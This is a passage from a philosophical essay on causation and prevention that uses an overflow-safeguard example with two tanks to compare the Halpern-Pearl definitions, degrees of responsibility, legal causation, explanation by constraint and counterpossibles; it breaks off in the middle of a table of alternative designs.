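In the early 1970s, Wesley Salmon described a man who regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. Salmon used the example against the theory that explaining an event means deducing it from a general law and particular facts. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so it follows that this man will not, but the pills do not explain why he didn't.

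Salmon's remedy was to require statistical relevance, which means that a factor must change the probability of the outcome within the group in question. For men, the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills:

P(pregnancy | man who takes the pills) = P(pregnancy | man) = 0

The alarm fails the same test in the plant as built, because the spare room makes the probability of an overflow zero with or without the alarm. But the man's condition is permanent for practical purposes, whereas the receiver has to be empty again before every transfer. If there is some chance that it isn't empty, the alarm changes the probability of an overflow and so becomes relevant.

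A safeguard with nothing to prevent can still do harm. Hitchcock discusses Germund Hesslow's example of birth-control pills, which can cause thrombosis (blood clots) directly but also prevent pregnancy, itself a significant cause of clots. Among fertile, sexually active women at otherwise low risk, the second effect was larger, so the pills lowered the risk overall. Hitchcock calls the two separate effects component effects and their combined result the net effect. For the man in Salmon's example, the pills could have only the harmful component effect. Likewise, a plant loses time if its alarm sometimes stops a healthy pump, and the alarm provides no protection while the spare room is reliably there.

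### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause was meant to handle cases in which two things are each enough for an outcome. It uses structural equations, like those for the tanks, and lets the user set variables by hand. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, compare two versions of the definition. In plain steps, the 2005 version is as follows:

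1. The candidate cause and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. It is possible to set some other variables, to their actual values or to different ones, so that changing the candidate then changes the outcome.
3. With the candidate back at its actual value, the outcome is the same as it really was. This must remain true if only some of the settings from step 2 are kept, and if any of the remaining variables are set to their actual values.
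4. The candidate includes nothing that the other steps do not need.

The equation for the tanks was O = P × F × N, where O is an overflow, P is a stuck pump, F is a failed alarm and N is too little room. On the day in question, P is 1 and the others are 0. If we set N to 1, as if there were too little room, changing F from 0 to 1 changes O from 0 to 1, so the alarm passes step 2. With F back at 0, O is 0 whatever N is, so the alarm also passes step 3. The alarm is therefore a cause of there being no overflow, and so is the spare room, by the same reasoning with F and N exchanged.

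Halpern's simpler 2015 version lets the user hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, and it drops step 3. Changing either F or N while the other is held at 0 makes no difference. Changing both produces an overflow, so the alarm and the room together are a cause, and each is part of it. Halpern suggests that when people say "cause," they usually mean what this definition calls part of a cause. Andreas and Günther find the definition odd, because when two conditions are both necessary for an outcome, it makes each a separate cause, even though that is the case in which people would most naturally call the pair the cause.

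Neither result matches the judgment that a first fielder preempts a second. To get that judgment, the modeller has to add a variable for what the backup actually did. Let R be 1 if the spare room takes the surplus liquid. Then

R = P × F × (1 − N)

O = P × F × (1 − R)

The alarm stopped the pump, so there was no surplus and R is 0. If R stays at 0 while F changes to 1, O becomes 1. The alarm is therefore now a cause by itself, even in the 2015 version. The room is not, because changing N has no effect on O while the alarm works.

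The same equations would describe a second fielder, a wall or a second alarm, so they cannot explain why people judge these cases differently. But in the test, holding R at 0 means something different for each backup. For a second alarm, it means imagining that the alarm fails to act, which sometimes happens. For the receiver, it means imagining that liquid flows into an empty space without filling it. The space could be missing, but if it is there, it cannot fail to hold the liquid. This is a good reason to distrust the test's result that the alarm alone prevented the overflow.

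### The antidote in harmless coffee

Bogus prevention causes a different problem. An assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard who knows nothing of this puts an antidote in it, and the victim survives. Let A be 1 if the assassin adds poison, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and S be 1 if the victim survives. Then S is 1 if there is no poison or there is an antidote:

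S = max(1 − A, B)

Now consider a forest fire that either lightning (L) or a dropped match (M) would have started, on a day when both occur:

Fire = max(L, M)

If L replaces 1 − A and M replaces B, the equations and actual values are the same in both cases. It seems right to call both the lightning and the match causes of the forest fire, but the antidote in the coffee did nothing. Any definition that uses only equations and values has to treat the two cases alike, and under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the antidote is a cause of survival.

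The tanks produce the same result on an ordinary day. The pump stops by itself, so P, F and N are all 0. If we set P and N to 1, changing F produces an overflow, so the 2005 version counts the alarm as a cause of the absence of overflow even though nothing went wrong.

Eric Hiddleston raised this problem in 2005 and answered it by separating powers to produce an effect from powers to prevent it. An antidote can use its power to prevent death only when something else has the power to kill. Ned Hall's 2007 solution uses default values instead. It tests for dependence only in versions of the situation that depart from the defaults in fewer ways than the actual one. With the lightning removed, the fire depends on the match. Survival never depends on the antidote, because adding poison would be a new departure from the defaults, which the test excludes.

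Hall's test might also explain the cricket examples. If a standing wall is a default and a second fielder in position is a departure from one, the test can remove the fielder but not the wall. The catch would then prevent the breakage only in the version with two fielders. Likewise, the alarm would get no credit while the receiver has enough room, since an empty space is a default. Halpern observes in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that Hall and Hitchcock both rely on an idea of what is normal that they don't include in the equations.

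Halpern and Hitchcock make that understanding explicit in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013). They rank possible worlds by how normal they are and add to the definition a condition that the witness, the world in which the outcome changes, must be at least as normal as the actual world. In the coffee example, they assume that people typically add neither poison nor antidote. The actual world has an unusual antidote, and the witness has an unusual dose of poison. They treat these worlds as incomparable, so the witness does not meet the condition and the antidote is not a cause. Their account also implies, less intuitively, that the absence of poison did not cause the victim to survive, because the witness is the same.

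Andreas and Günther question the ranking. Each world contains one unusual act, and if the worlds were equally normal rather than incomparable, the antidote would again count as a cause. The solution therefore depends on this fine distinction, for which there is little independent evidence.

The ranking can also give the wrong answer when people's habits are different. Suppose that assassins at this court nearly always use poison and bodyguards nearly always forget the antidote. The witness, with poison and no antidote, is then the more normal world. If the assassin holds back one morning and the bodyguard remembers the antidote, the amended 2005 definition makes the antidote a cause of survival. But the coffee was harmless that morning, so this should still count as bogus prevention, however common real poisonings have been.

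Another of Andreas and Günther's objections concerns a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and is unhurt. The boulder's fall did not cause the hiker to be unhurt. The amended definition at first gives this result, because its witness would have to contain a boulder that rolls without having fallen. But suppose the modeller adds a variable for a second boulder, which did not fall and would not have made the hiker duck. A world in which only the second boulder falls seems as normal as the actual one, and in that world the boulder hits the hiker. The first boulder's fall then counts as a cause of the hiker being unhurt, although the modeller has only recorded something that did not happen.

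Appealing to defaults therefore solves the standard example but not the general problem. This matters especially in safety analysis because a thorough analyst lists many accidents that did not happen, and each addition could change the result the definition gives for the others.

### How responsible was the alarm?

The definitions so far give yes-or-no answers. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, introduce degrees. Their example is an election with 11 voters, in which each supporter of the winner is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 victory. The degree of responsibility is

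1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. At 6–5, any supporter could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. At 11–0, five other people would have to change their votes first, so the degree is 1/6. Something that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

The alarm's degree of responsibility for there being no overflow, given in the table, depends on whether the modeller may change the amount of room in the receiver.

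| Situation | Room may be varied | Room held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pump sticks, alarm works, receiver empty | 1/2 | 0 |
| Pump stops normally, alarm in order, receiver empty | 1/3 | 0 |
| Pump sticks, alarm works, 3 cubic metres left in receiver | 1 | 1 |

The first row needs one change, because the outcome depends on the alarm once there is too little room. The second row needs two, because the pump must also stick. The room has the same degree as the alarm in both rows, provided it is allowed to vary. If the room is fixed, it is no longer a variable and has no degree, and when the receiver is empty, nothing in the model is responsible for the dry floor.

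These fractions are not probabilities or shares of the reduction in risk. The 11 voters' degrees add up to almost 2. Each change also counts the same regardless of its size, so the fractions depend on how finely the modeller divides the plant into variables. Suppose overfilling the supply tank requires both removing a lock and ignoring a warning. If the modeller represents these steps as two variables, two changes are needed instead of one, and the alarm's degree falls from 1/2 to 1/3 although the plant is the same.

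Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect given what that person knows. "Blame" is an awkward word for a good outcome, but the calculation is useful. Suppose the pump sticks and the alarm works, and an engineer is 95% sure that the receiver was empty and thinks there is a 5% chance that it held 3 cubic metres. If the room may be varied, the alarm's expected degree of responsibility is 0.95 × 1/2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.525. If the room is held fixed, it is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, which equals the engineer's doubt about the constraint. This gives the manager a better answer than either cricket argument. Someone who treats the spare room as a fixed fact should value the alarm in proportion to the chance of being wrong about the room.

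### The brakes that nobody used

The law also deals with the reverse of the two tanks case, in which two safeguards are missing and the harm occurs. Fischer's *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers* analyses an example based on a 1928 Alabama case. A rental company fails to find and repair a car's faulty brakes. The driver, unaware of the fault, never tries to brake and hits a pedestrian. Preventing the injury would have required both working brakes and a driver who used them.

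Lawyers usually begin with the "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's conduct. The driver can say that braking would have been useless, and the company can say that the driver would not have used good brakes anyway. Under this test alone, neither defendant caused the injury.

In Fischer's simple model, the brakes operate only if the company has repaired them and the driver applies them, and the car hits the pedestrian unless they operate. Under the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition, the company's failure to repair the brakes and the driver's failure to apply them are both causes. Under the later version, they are parts of one cause. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each failure a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Swapping the company and the driver leaves the model unchanged, so no definition that relies only on the model's structure can treat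 them differently. Under Skow's distinction between interrupting a preventer and blocking it in advance, neither failure would count as a cause, because no braking had begun.

The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with the structural-equation definition. The driver's failure to press the pedal and the fault in the brakes both appear to pass the test, so in 2011 Wright looked at where the braking process first stopped. It stopped at the pedal, before the faulty parts could have any effect, and Wright concluded that only the driver was a cause. In 2022 Wright instead gave priority to the fault in the brakes, which existed before the driver failed to act.

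Wright supported the earlier view with the cricket example, holding that the first fielder prevents the breakage whether the backup is another fielder or a brick wall. Fischer finds this implausible for the wall because there is no realistic chance that the ball gets past it, which is much the same reason Collins gives. The faulty brakes resemble the wall, because it is equally unrealistic to suppose they would have worked if the driver had pressed the pedal.

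Fischer then tries to build a model in which the driver does come first. This works if the brakes "fail" only when somebody applies them. Nobody applied them on the day, so they did not fail, and if we hold that fixed, the injury depends on the driver alone. Fischer objects that this is a strange way to describe broken brakes, and that no physical process would connect the driver's inaction to the injury except through the brakes. The variable R for the spare room has a similar fault. It is 0 only because no surplus liquid arrived, and holding it at 0 while liquid flows in means supposing that the room is there but does not take in the liquid.

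More evidence could justify treating the driver and the company differently. If the driver could also have swerved, the injury would depend on the driver's conduct even if the brakes didn't work, and the driver would be the sole cause. If the driver didn't brake because they learned at the last moment that the brakes were faulty, the company's failure would have contributed to the driver's. Fischer mainly argues that causal models are useful because they help lawyers find facts like these, even when no definition settles the case.

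Something close to the last possibility could happen in the plant. If staff stop testing the alarm because they know about the spare room in the receiver, the spare room is part of the reason the alarm fails. If somebody then left liquid in the receiver, the plant would have neither safeguard. A model with separate variables for the two safeguards and no connection between them would leave out this link.

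### Two questions in place of one

Recent work on autonomous systems suggests splitting the question of which barrier prevented the harm into what was sufficient and what was necessary. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) analyses simulated crashes of a self-driving car on a track with obstacles. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of obstacles that would cause the same crash with all the others removed. A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose removal would avoid the crash. In one example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore does not avoid the crash, but removing both 1 and 3 does.

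The method for finding necessary explanations ranks obstacles by their estimated degree of responsibility. An obstacle's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. Yaacov and colleagues tested the method on 100 crashes for each of 15 track designs in two simulators. In every setting, it needed fewer simulation runs on average than an exhaustive search. On one narrow, winding track with 19 obstacles, it needed 2,076 runs instead of 2,816. Changing only the obstacles it identified produced safe versions of the scene that were usually closer to the original than those from two other methods.

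The same definitions can also be applied to a harm that did not occur. When the pump sticks and the alarm works, the alarm is sufficient for a dry floor, and so is the spare room. The only necessary explanation is the pair, because an overflow requires the loss of both. An engineer needs the sufficient explanations to decide whether one safeguard can be out of service for a day, and the necessary one to find the combination of failures to guard against. Neither task requires deciding which safeguard prevented the overflow.

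The answer still depends on what can be varied. Yaacov and colleagues did not let their method remove the obstacle that the car hit, since doing so would always avoid the crash and would be uninformative. They also assume that a necessary explanation exists, which is reasonable for a crash because clearing the whole track should avoid it. For the tanks, the assumption holds only if the room can be missing in the model. If the modeller holds the room fixed, there is no overflow even with the alarm removed and the pump stuck, so the dry floor has no necessary explanation.

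## Can a fact that could not have been otherwise explain why no harm occurred?

A modeller who treats the spare room in the receiver as fixed will find nothing responsible for the dry floor, but could still explain why it is dry. The supply tank holds 8 cubic metres and the receiver has room for 10, so everything in the tank would fit. Some philosophers think that a fact like this explains an outcome without causing it, by showing that the outcome could not have been otherwise.

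### Strawberries and knots

A mother tries and fails to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, explains her failure by the fact that 3 does not divide 23 evenly. Lange also discusses the trefoil, the simplest knot in a closed loop. Nobody has ever untied one without cutting it, because no amount of bending and pulling in three dimensions turns a trefoil into a plain ring. By contrast, if people had failed only because the rope was too hot to touch, someone with gloves could have succeeded.

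Many explanations use mathematics only to describe causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* gives the example of why Halley's comet has an orbit of 75 years. Lange argues that the strawberry explanation also names a cause. The mother would have succeeded with 24 strawberries, so on most theories of causation the number of strawberries was one cause of her failure. But for Lange, an explanation is causal if it works by describing causes or, more broadly, the world's network of causal relations. The strawberry explanation instead works by ruling out equal shares of 23 whole things however they come to be arranged, and it would do so even in a world without causes.

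A critic could reply that strawberries do not multiply when someone hands them out, which is a causal fact. Lange answers that anyone asking the question already takes this fact for granted. Similarly, nobody in eighteenth-century Königsberg could cross each of the city's seven bridges exactly once in a single walk. A walker who passes through a district uses one bridge to enter and another to leave, so only the districts where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges, and all four of Königsberg's districts had an odd number. If a bridge had collapsed halfway through a walk, that walk would not have counted as an attempt. Lange's explanations therefore combine necessary facts with contingent ones that are part of the task.

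In the plant, the necessary fact is that 8 is less than 10. The task includes the tank sizes, the empty receiver and the single supply pipe. If the receiver still holds 3 cubic metres and overflows, then on Lange's account the constraint did not fail, because this was a different task. That gives the investigators a clear answer, but it also means that no failure of the constraint will ever be recorded. Keeping records this way is acceptable only if somebody also counts how often the task was different.

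The question can also rest on the assumption that the liquid's volume stays constant. If the liquid froths, 8 cubic metres of it can overflow a 10-cubic-metre tank. A philosopher may treat constant volume as part of the task, but an engineer should state it in the safety case, where an assessor can ask whether the liquid might froth.

### Stronger and weaker necessity

Lange ranks necessities by strength. Ordinary causal laws, such as the law of gravitation, rank lowest. Laws that any force would have to obey, such as Newton's second law of motion and the conservation laws, rank above them, and mathematical truths rank highest.

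The ranking depends on which facts would still have held if lower-ranked ones had been different. In 1917 the physicist Paul Ehrenfest showed that if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, planets would eventually hit the Sun or escape from it. His calculation assumes that Newton's second law would still have held. Mathematical truths would have held even if the second law had not. *Explanations by Constraint*, a later paper that looks for constraints in linguistics as well as physics, similarly defines a constraint as a principle that would still have held if the ordinary laws had been different.

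Lange also distinguishes constraints from coincidences. Conservation of energy would be a constraint if it limited what forces there could be, and a coincidence if each force just happened to conserve energy. A plant's safety can be of either kind. Suppose none of its three pumps is strong enough to push liquid over a certain wall. That protection is a coincidence, because buying a stronger fourth pump could end it. But if the supply holds only 8 cubic metres, that limit is a constraint, because no pump can deliver more, however strong.

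This is an advantage of explaining by constraint, as Lange shows with a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. It has at least four positions in which it can rest. A physicist can find them by calculating the forces, which is a causal explanation. Lange's alternative starts from the fact that two angles fix the pendulum's position. All the possible pairs of angles together form a surface shaped like a ring doughnut. For a smoothly varying quantity on that surface, such as the pendulum's energy,

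minima − saddle points + maxima = 0

There must be at least one minimum and one maximum, so there are at least two saddle points. The pendulum can rest at any of these points, so it has at least four resting positions. The same reasoning covers pendulums with springs or uneven weights. If we calculated the forces on each pendulum separately, it would look like a coincidence that they all have at least four. Likewise, two plants with different pumps and alarms may both be unable to overflow because each can hold more than its supply can deliver. An engineer who explained each plant's record by its own equipment would miss this shared reason.

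The two-tank argument draws on all three levels of the ranking. The subtraction belongs at the top, the conservation of the liquid in the middle, and the forces between its molecules, which determine how much it swells, at the bottom. The floor therefore had to stay dry only in a weaker sense than the one in which equal shares are impossible, unless the question already assumes that the liquid's volume stays the same.

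Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, object that Lange's account ignores the direction of explanation. If all 8 cubic metres moved and 1 spilled, the receiver must have held 3 at the start. The arithmetic is just as certain, but it does not explain why anyone left 3 cubic metres there. In *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations*, Povich reports that Lange replies by again appealing to what belongs to the task. On Lange's view, the size of the spill is not part of transferring the liquid, so it cannot help explain the leftover liquid. This reply makes the explanation depend even more on how someone words the question.

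### The star that stopped collapsing

In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis discusses an explanation that Peter Railton suggested for why a star collapsing under its own weight stops collapsing. Under the Pauli exclusion principle, a law of quantum physics, no two electrons can be in the same state, and any denser star would violate the principle. On this account, the collapse stops without anything pushing back against it, because the star has no denser state to enter, much as the supply tank has no ninth cubic metre to deliver.

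This looks like an explanation without a cause, which would be a problem for Lewis's view that explanations give information about causal histories. Lewis replies that the information can be negative. If someone asks about Arctic penguins, the best answer is that there are none. Similarly, someone who learns that the star's halt had no causes, apart from those of the collapse itself, has learned something about the halt's causal history.

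Skow, in *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?*, points out that the physics in the example is wrong. The exclusion principle forces many of the electrons into states of high energy even when the star is cold by the standards of thermodynamics. Compressing the star raises their energy further, and this produces an outward pressure:

P = −∂U/∂V

Here P is the pressure, U is the internal energy and V is the volume, and the minus sign means energy rises as volume falls. Denser states also exist, because the electrons have infinitely many energy levels to occupy. The star stops contracting because the outward pressure balances gravity, and this is an ordinary causal explanation of why it stops there.

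The mistake would be serious in a safety case. A balance of forces can fail, and a white dwarf of more than about 1.4 times the Sun's mass cannot support itself this way and collapses further. Anyone who had assumed the star had "no denser state" would have assigned zero probability to that collapse. When an engineer claims that a system has no other state to move into, an assessor should ask whether a force is holding it in place and how strong that force is.

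Skow then looks for a better example and imagines a law that nothing can leave a certain giant sphere, and a body that travels to the edge and stops. If space near the edge slows things down, that friction causes the body to stop. If instead the law about the edge overrides the laws of motion, the stop may have no cause. Skow counts the explanation as causal even then, because information about what it would have taken for something else to happen is causal information. Here the information is that nothing physically possible would have made a body on that path cross the edge.

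Skow extends this to mathematics. If temperature and air pressure vary continuously over the Earth's surface, a theorem guarantees that at least one pair of directly opposite points has the same temperature and pressure. Even a violation of the laws of nature could not have prevented this, and Skow counts that fact as causal information too.

Lange would object that every fact carries some information about causes, and that it matters whether a fact explains because of that information. Skow answers a similar objection by saying that one cannot separate "the law required it" from "nothing could have prevented it". If so, the disagreement is mostly about how widely to use the word "causal". Lange and Skow agree that changing earlier events, within the limits of the set-up, would have made no difference.

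A manager can use that information because it means no fault in the pump or the alarm could have caused an overflow with the tanks in that condition. But the floor could easily have been wet, since leaving 3 cubic metres in the receiver would have been enough.

### Which constraints can a plant lose?

James Woodward's test makes this difference precise. As *The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation* summarises it, an explanation reveals causal dependence by showing what would have been different if someone had changed features of the situation. Such knowledge is valuable because it helps people control things. By this test, "the meteor is slower than light because nothing can travel faster" is not a causal explanation, since it identifies nothing that anyone could change. Skow replies that learning there is nothing anyone could change is the limiting case of the same kind of knowledge.

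The size of the receiver easily passes Woodward's test. If someone replaces the receiver with a 7-cubic-metre tank, a stuck pump and a failed alarm will cause a spill. The fact that 8 is less than 10 fails the test because nobody can change it.

Lauren Ross uses Woodward's ideas to challenge the assumption that constraints are never causes. For Ross (2023), a constraint limits the range of possible outcomes, usually stays fixed while other factors vary, and shapes a process without triggering it. Ross distinguishes three types:

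- A law-based constraint is a law of nature that nobody can alter. For example, halving the radius of a blood vessel makes its resistance to flow 16 times greater, which limits how narrow a working vessel can be.
- With a mathematical constraint, people may be able to alter the arrangement, but a proof establishes what follows from it. The builders of Königsberg could have added a bridge, and Euler's argument would have shown whether the walk had become possible.
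- A causal constraint is something people can alter, and they need observation to find out what follows. River banks constrain the water between them in this way.

A single limit can depend on several types of fact. An ant the size of an elephant would collapse, partly because its weight would grow with the cube of its length while the cross-section of its legs grew only with the square. This scaling follows from geometry, but the collapse also depends on gravity and the strength of the ant's legs.

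The tanks are also a mixed case. Conservation of the liquid is a law-based constraint. The sizes of the tanks are like the layout of the bridges, because a builder can change them, but once they are set, the result follows by subtraction. The walls are a causal constraint, since they hold the liquid only while they are sound. Lange would probably not call the walls a constraint, because they lack special necessity. But the walls and the sizes are the only parts of the argument that can stop being true at a plant, so Ross's broader use of "constraint" is more helpful to someone deciding what to inspect.

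### "Had 8 not been less than 10"

The counterfactual test is easy to apply to the receiver's size, because the receiver could well have been smaller. "Had the liquid doubled in volume in the pipe" describes something that would break a law of nature, but most philosophers accept that a world with other laws is possible. "Had 8 not been less than 10" is a counterpossible, which Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* defines as a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent (the part after "if" or "had").

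Under the standard theory, the answer depends on the most similar possible worlds where the first half holds, but there are no possible worlds where 8 is not less than 10. So there is none where the first half holds and the second fails, and the theory counts the whole sentence as true. In the same way, "every overflow at this plant happened on a Tuesday" is true if the plant has never had an overflow. It follows that both of these sentences are true:

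- Had 8 not been less than 10, the receiver would have overflowed.
- Had 8 not been less than 10, the receiver would not have overflowed.

A test that gives both answers cannot show whether the arithmetic mattered. Briggs, in *Counterpossible Triviality, Potentiality, and Actuality*, considers this a defect, because some counterpossibles express substantial scientific truths and others are false.

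Timothy Williamson defends the standard result, that every counterpossible (a conditional that supposes something impossible) is true. In one argument, he supposes that 5 + 7 were 13. Since 5 + 7 is 12, 12 would be 13, and subtracting 12 from both sides would make 0 equal to 1, so a plant that had 0 overflows would have had 1. He also points to proofs by contradiction, in which a mathematician supposes something impossible, such as a largest prime number, and correctly draws incompatible conclusions from it. Williamson suggests that people feel one of two opposite counterpossibles must be false because they rely on a rule of thumb. Once they have accepted "if A, then B", they reject "if A, then not B". This rule works well unless A is impossible.

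The main alternative, which Daniel Nolan developed in the 1990s, adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. A counterpossible is then true if its second half holds in the closest impossible worlds where its first half holds. Berto, French and colleagues (2017) defend the common-sense view that some counterpossibles are true and others false, and *Against Vacuism* applies the method to mathematics. Nolan can accept Williamson's point about proofs. In a proof, people may assert any conditional whose second half follows validly from the first, but in other conversations a valid inference may not be enough.

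Computer science provides some of the best evidence for this view. No computer procedure can decide which formulas of first-order logic are valid, but Matthias Jenny argues that specialists still distinguish between what would and would not follow if one existed. They accept that such a procedure would let us decide whether any given program eventually stops, but deny that it would let us decide every question of arithmetic. *The counterpossibles of science* questions whether scientists' reasoning in such examples is really counterfactual and whether what they suppose is really impossible.

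In the tank example, it is hard to say which impossible world is closest to the actual one. In one impossible world, 8 exceeds 10 and the floor is wet. In another, 8 exceeds 10 and everything else is unchanged, including the dry floor. The laws of nature help to rank possible worlds, but it is much less clear how to rank these two.

### Changing a number without changing everything

In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) propose handling such cases by first deciding what to hold fixed, then changing one mathematical fact and tracing the consequences for the physical world.

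Baron and colleagues' main example is a cicada that emerges every 13 years. One explanation for this cycle is that 13 is prime, so the cicada rarely emerges at the same time as predators with shorter cycles. Baron and colleagues want to make sense of the claim that if 13 had also had the factors 2 and 6, these cicadas would not have had 13-year cycles. They replace multiplication with a function that differs only in making 2 times 6 equal 13. They also hold fixed the match between numbers and years, so 13 years now divides into six two-year periods. Predators with two-year cycles would then meet the cicadas more often, and a 13-year cycle would no longer be an advantage.

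The procedure doesn't make every counterpossible true. If 5 and 7 had also been factors of 12, a 12-year cycle would have been worse, but a 13-year cycle would still have been good. So it is false that the cicadas would then have abandoned their 13-year cycle.

Baron and colleagues object that the "5 + 7 = 13" argument holds too much fixed. When John wore a green jacket and someone asks what would have happened if he had worn a blue one, nobody concludes that green would have been blue. They also answer the worry that people who try to imagine different mathematics are only imagining different meanings for words. The Riemann hypothesis was still unproved in 2017, and mathematicians could ask what would follow if it were true and what would follow if it were false. One of those suppositions was impossible, but both were about the hypothesis and not about its name.

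A similar change for the tanks would put 8 between 10 and 11 and leave the other numbers where they are. If larger numbers still stand for larger volumes, 8 cubic metres no longer fit into a 10-cubic-metre tank. But a tank that fills steadily reaches 8 cubic metres before 9. If we keep that fact too, the receiver overflows at 8 and has room again at 9. If we drop it, we have also changed how tanks fill.

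Baron and colleagues accept that such choices depend on the speaker's interests. They also assume that their cicada conditionals are true and look for a procedure that gives this result. The procedure therefore cannot be independent evidence that arithmetic made a difference, at the plant or elsewhere. An engineer who tries to picture 8 exceeding 10 will probably picture a supply larger than the receiver, which is an ordinary possibility whose consequences can be worked out in the usual way.

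### Models that forbid impossible settings

A related weakness of the structural-equation models used so far is that a modeller can set any variables to any values at once, even when the values contradict each other. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) illustrates this with cholesterol. In a simple version, total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. An ordinary model lets a researcher set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, although 120 and 70 make 190.

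The same can happen with the tanks. As before, let s be the amount in the supply tank and r the amount already in the receiver, and let t be their total:

t = s + r

In the plant as built, s is 8 and r is 0. An ordinary model lets us keep both values and set t to 11. If the pump sticks and the alarm fails, the model predicts a spill of 1 cubic metre of liquid that nobody put into either tank.

Beckers and colleagues add a list of permitted combinations of values to the model. A statement of the form "if we set these variables to these values, the result would be X" is true when X holds in every permitted combination that also fits the remaining equations. With s at 8, r at 0 and t at 11, no permitted combination is left, so every such statement is true, including contradictory ones, as in the standard treatment of counterpossibles. Their language also includes a stronger form, which is true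 only if at least one permitted combination remains and gives the stated result. An engineer should always ask for the stronger form.

The extension must also let the modeller disconnect a variable from whatever normally fixes its value. Suppose a model contains the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the weather fixes the Celsius value at 35. Setting the Fahrenheit value to 104, which equals 40 °C, conflicts with that Celsius value, so the model permits no combination of the two. The modeller first has to disconnect the Celsius value from the weather so that it can follow the Fahrenheit value. The model can then give a useful result, in this case that a vulnerable patient suffers heatstroke.

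For the tanks, the result of setting t to 11 depends on what the modeller disconnects. A normal transfer is 5 cubic metres, so the last column shows how much more the receiver can take after the pump should have stopped.

| Disconnected | Result of setting t to 11 | Meaning at the plant | Room left after a normal transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No permitted combination | None | None defined |
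| r | r becomes 3 | Somebody left liquid in the receiver | 2 cubic metres |
| s | s becomes 11 | The supply tank holds more | 5 cubic metres |
| Both | Any s and r that add up to 11 | Not specified | Depends on s and r |

In both the second and third rows, 1 cubic metre spills if the pump drains the supply tank. But with the larger supply, operators have two and a half times as long to notice the stuck pump. Beckers and colleagues, following earlier authors, call a change like the one in the last row ambiguous. A rise in total cholesterol is also ambiguous. It can be bad or good, because LDL damages arteries and HDL protects them.

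"What if there had been too little room?" is therefore an incomplete question until someone specifies how the room was lost.

The list of permitted combinations also needs checking. Beckers and colleagues intend it for relations that are not causal, such as sums and unit conversions, but the mathematics works with any list. Because the operating manual requires an empty receiver, a modeller could add the rule that r is always 0. The model would then treat an instruction to staff as if it were arithmetic, and every question about leftover liquid would have a trivial answer.

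### Did the choice of design cause the dry floor?

One way to combine these ideas is to say that the choice of design caused the absence of overflow, while the constraint explains it. The plant chose to order a 10-cubic-metre receiver and could have ordered something else, whereas the arithmetic could not have been different. This division is compatible with Lange's account, on which the number of strawberries was a cause of the mother's failure but the explanation is still non-causal. The proposal also suits a safety case, because people can review and protect a decision.

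This explanation works less well on an ordinary day. If the pump stops by itself, the floor stays dry whatever the size of the receiver, so the choice of receiver affects only whether an overflow could happen. With a receiver of 7 cubic metres, an overflow would be possible during every transfer, including the ones that go well. The choice is therefore always relevant to why an overflow is impossible, but it is relevant to why none occurs only when the pump sticks and the alarm fails. Even then, someone who denies that absences have causes will not call the choice a cause.

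The link between the design and the impossibility is probably not causal either. Skow sets aside explanations in which one fact holds in virtue of another, as when a chemist explains a pane of glass's fragility by describing its molecules. The molecules do not first exist and then bring about the fragility. The order for the receiver caused the plant to have a tank of a certain size, but an overflow is impossible in virtue of that size and the other conditions, much as the glass is fragile in virtue of its molecules. The proposal is right that the first step is causal, but it makes the choice of receiver sound more directly connected to the dry floor than it is.

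The other half of the proposal depends on how someone asks the question. *The Narrow Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation* suggests narrowing the fact to be explained until it depends on mathematics alone. The answer to "Why did the receiver stay dry last Tuesday?" includes the sizes of the tanks and the work of whoever emptied the receiver. The answer to "Why did 8 cubic metres not overfill an empty tank of 10?" depends only on the arithmetic, because the questioner has already supplied everything else. The constraint seems to provide the whole explanation in the second case, but no change at the plant could affect that answer, so the broader question is more useful for a safety case.

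### Compared with which other design?

The choice of a design can get credit only if there is another design to compare it with. On Lewis's account of contrastive questions, a good answer gives something that differs between the actual case and the stated alternatives. Asked why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, Lewis could answer that Monash University had invited him. It would have been wrong to answer that he liked going to places where he had good friends, because he had good friends in the other cities too.

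The next table compares the plant as built with four other designs. The earlier figures still apply: 52 transfers a year, a pump that sticks one time in a hundred, and an alarm that fails one time in ten. The assumptions are that the receiver always starts empty, that a second alarm would be as reliable as the first and independent of it, and that the pump drains the supply tank if nothing stops it.

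| Alternative design | Expected overflows a year | Size of each overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver of 7 cubic metres | 0.052 | 1 cubic metre |
| Receiver of 7 cubic metres and a second alarm | 0.0052 | 1 cubic metre |
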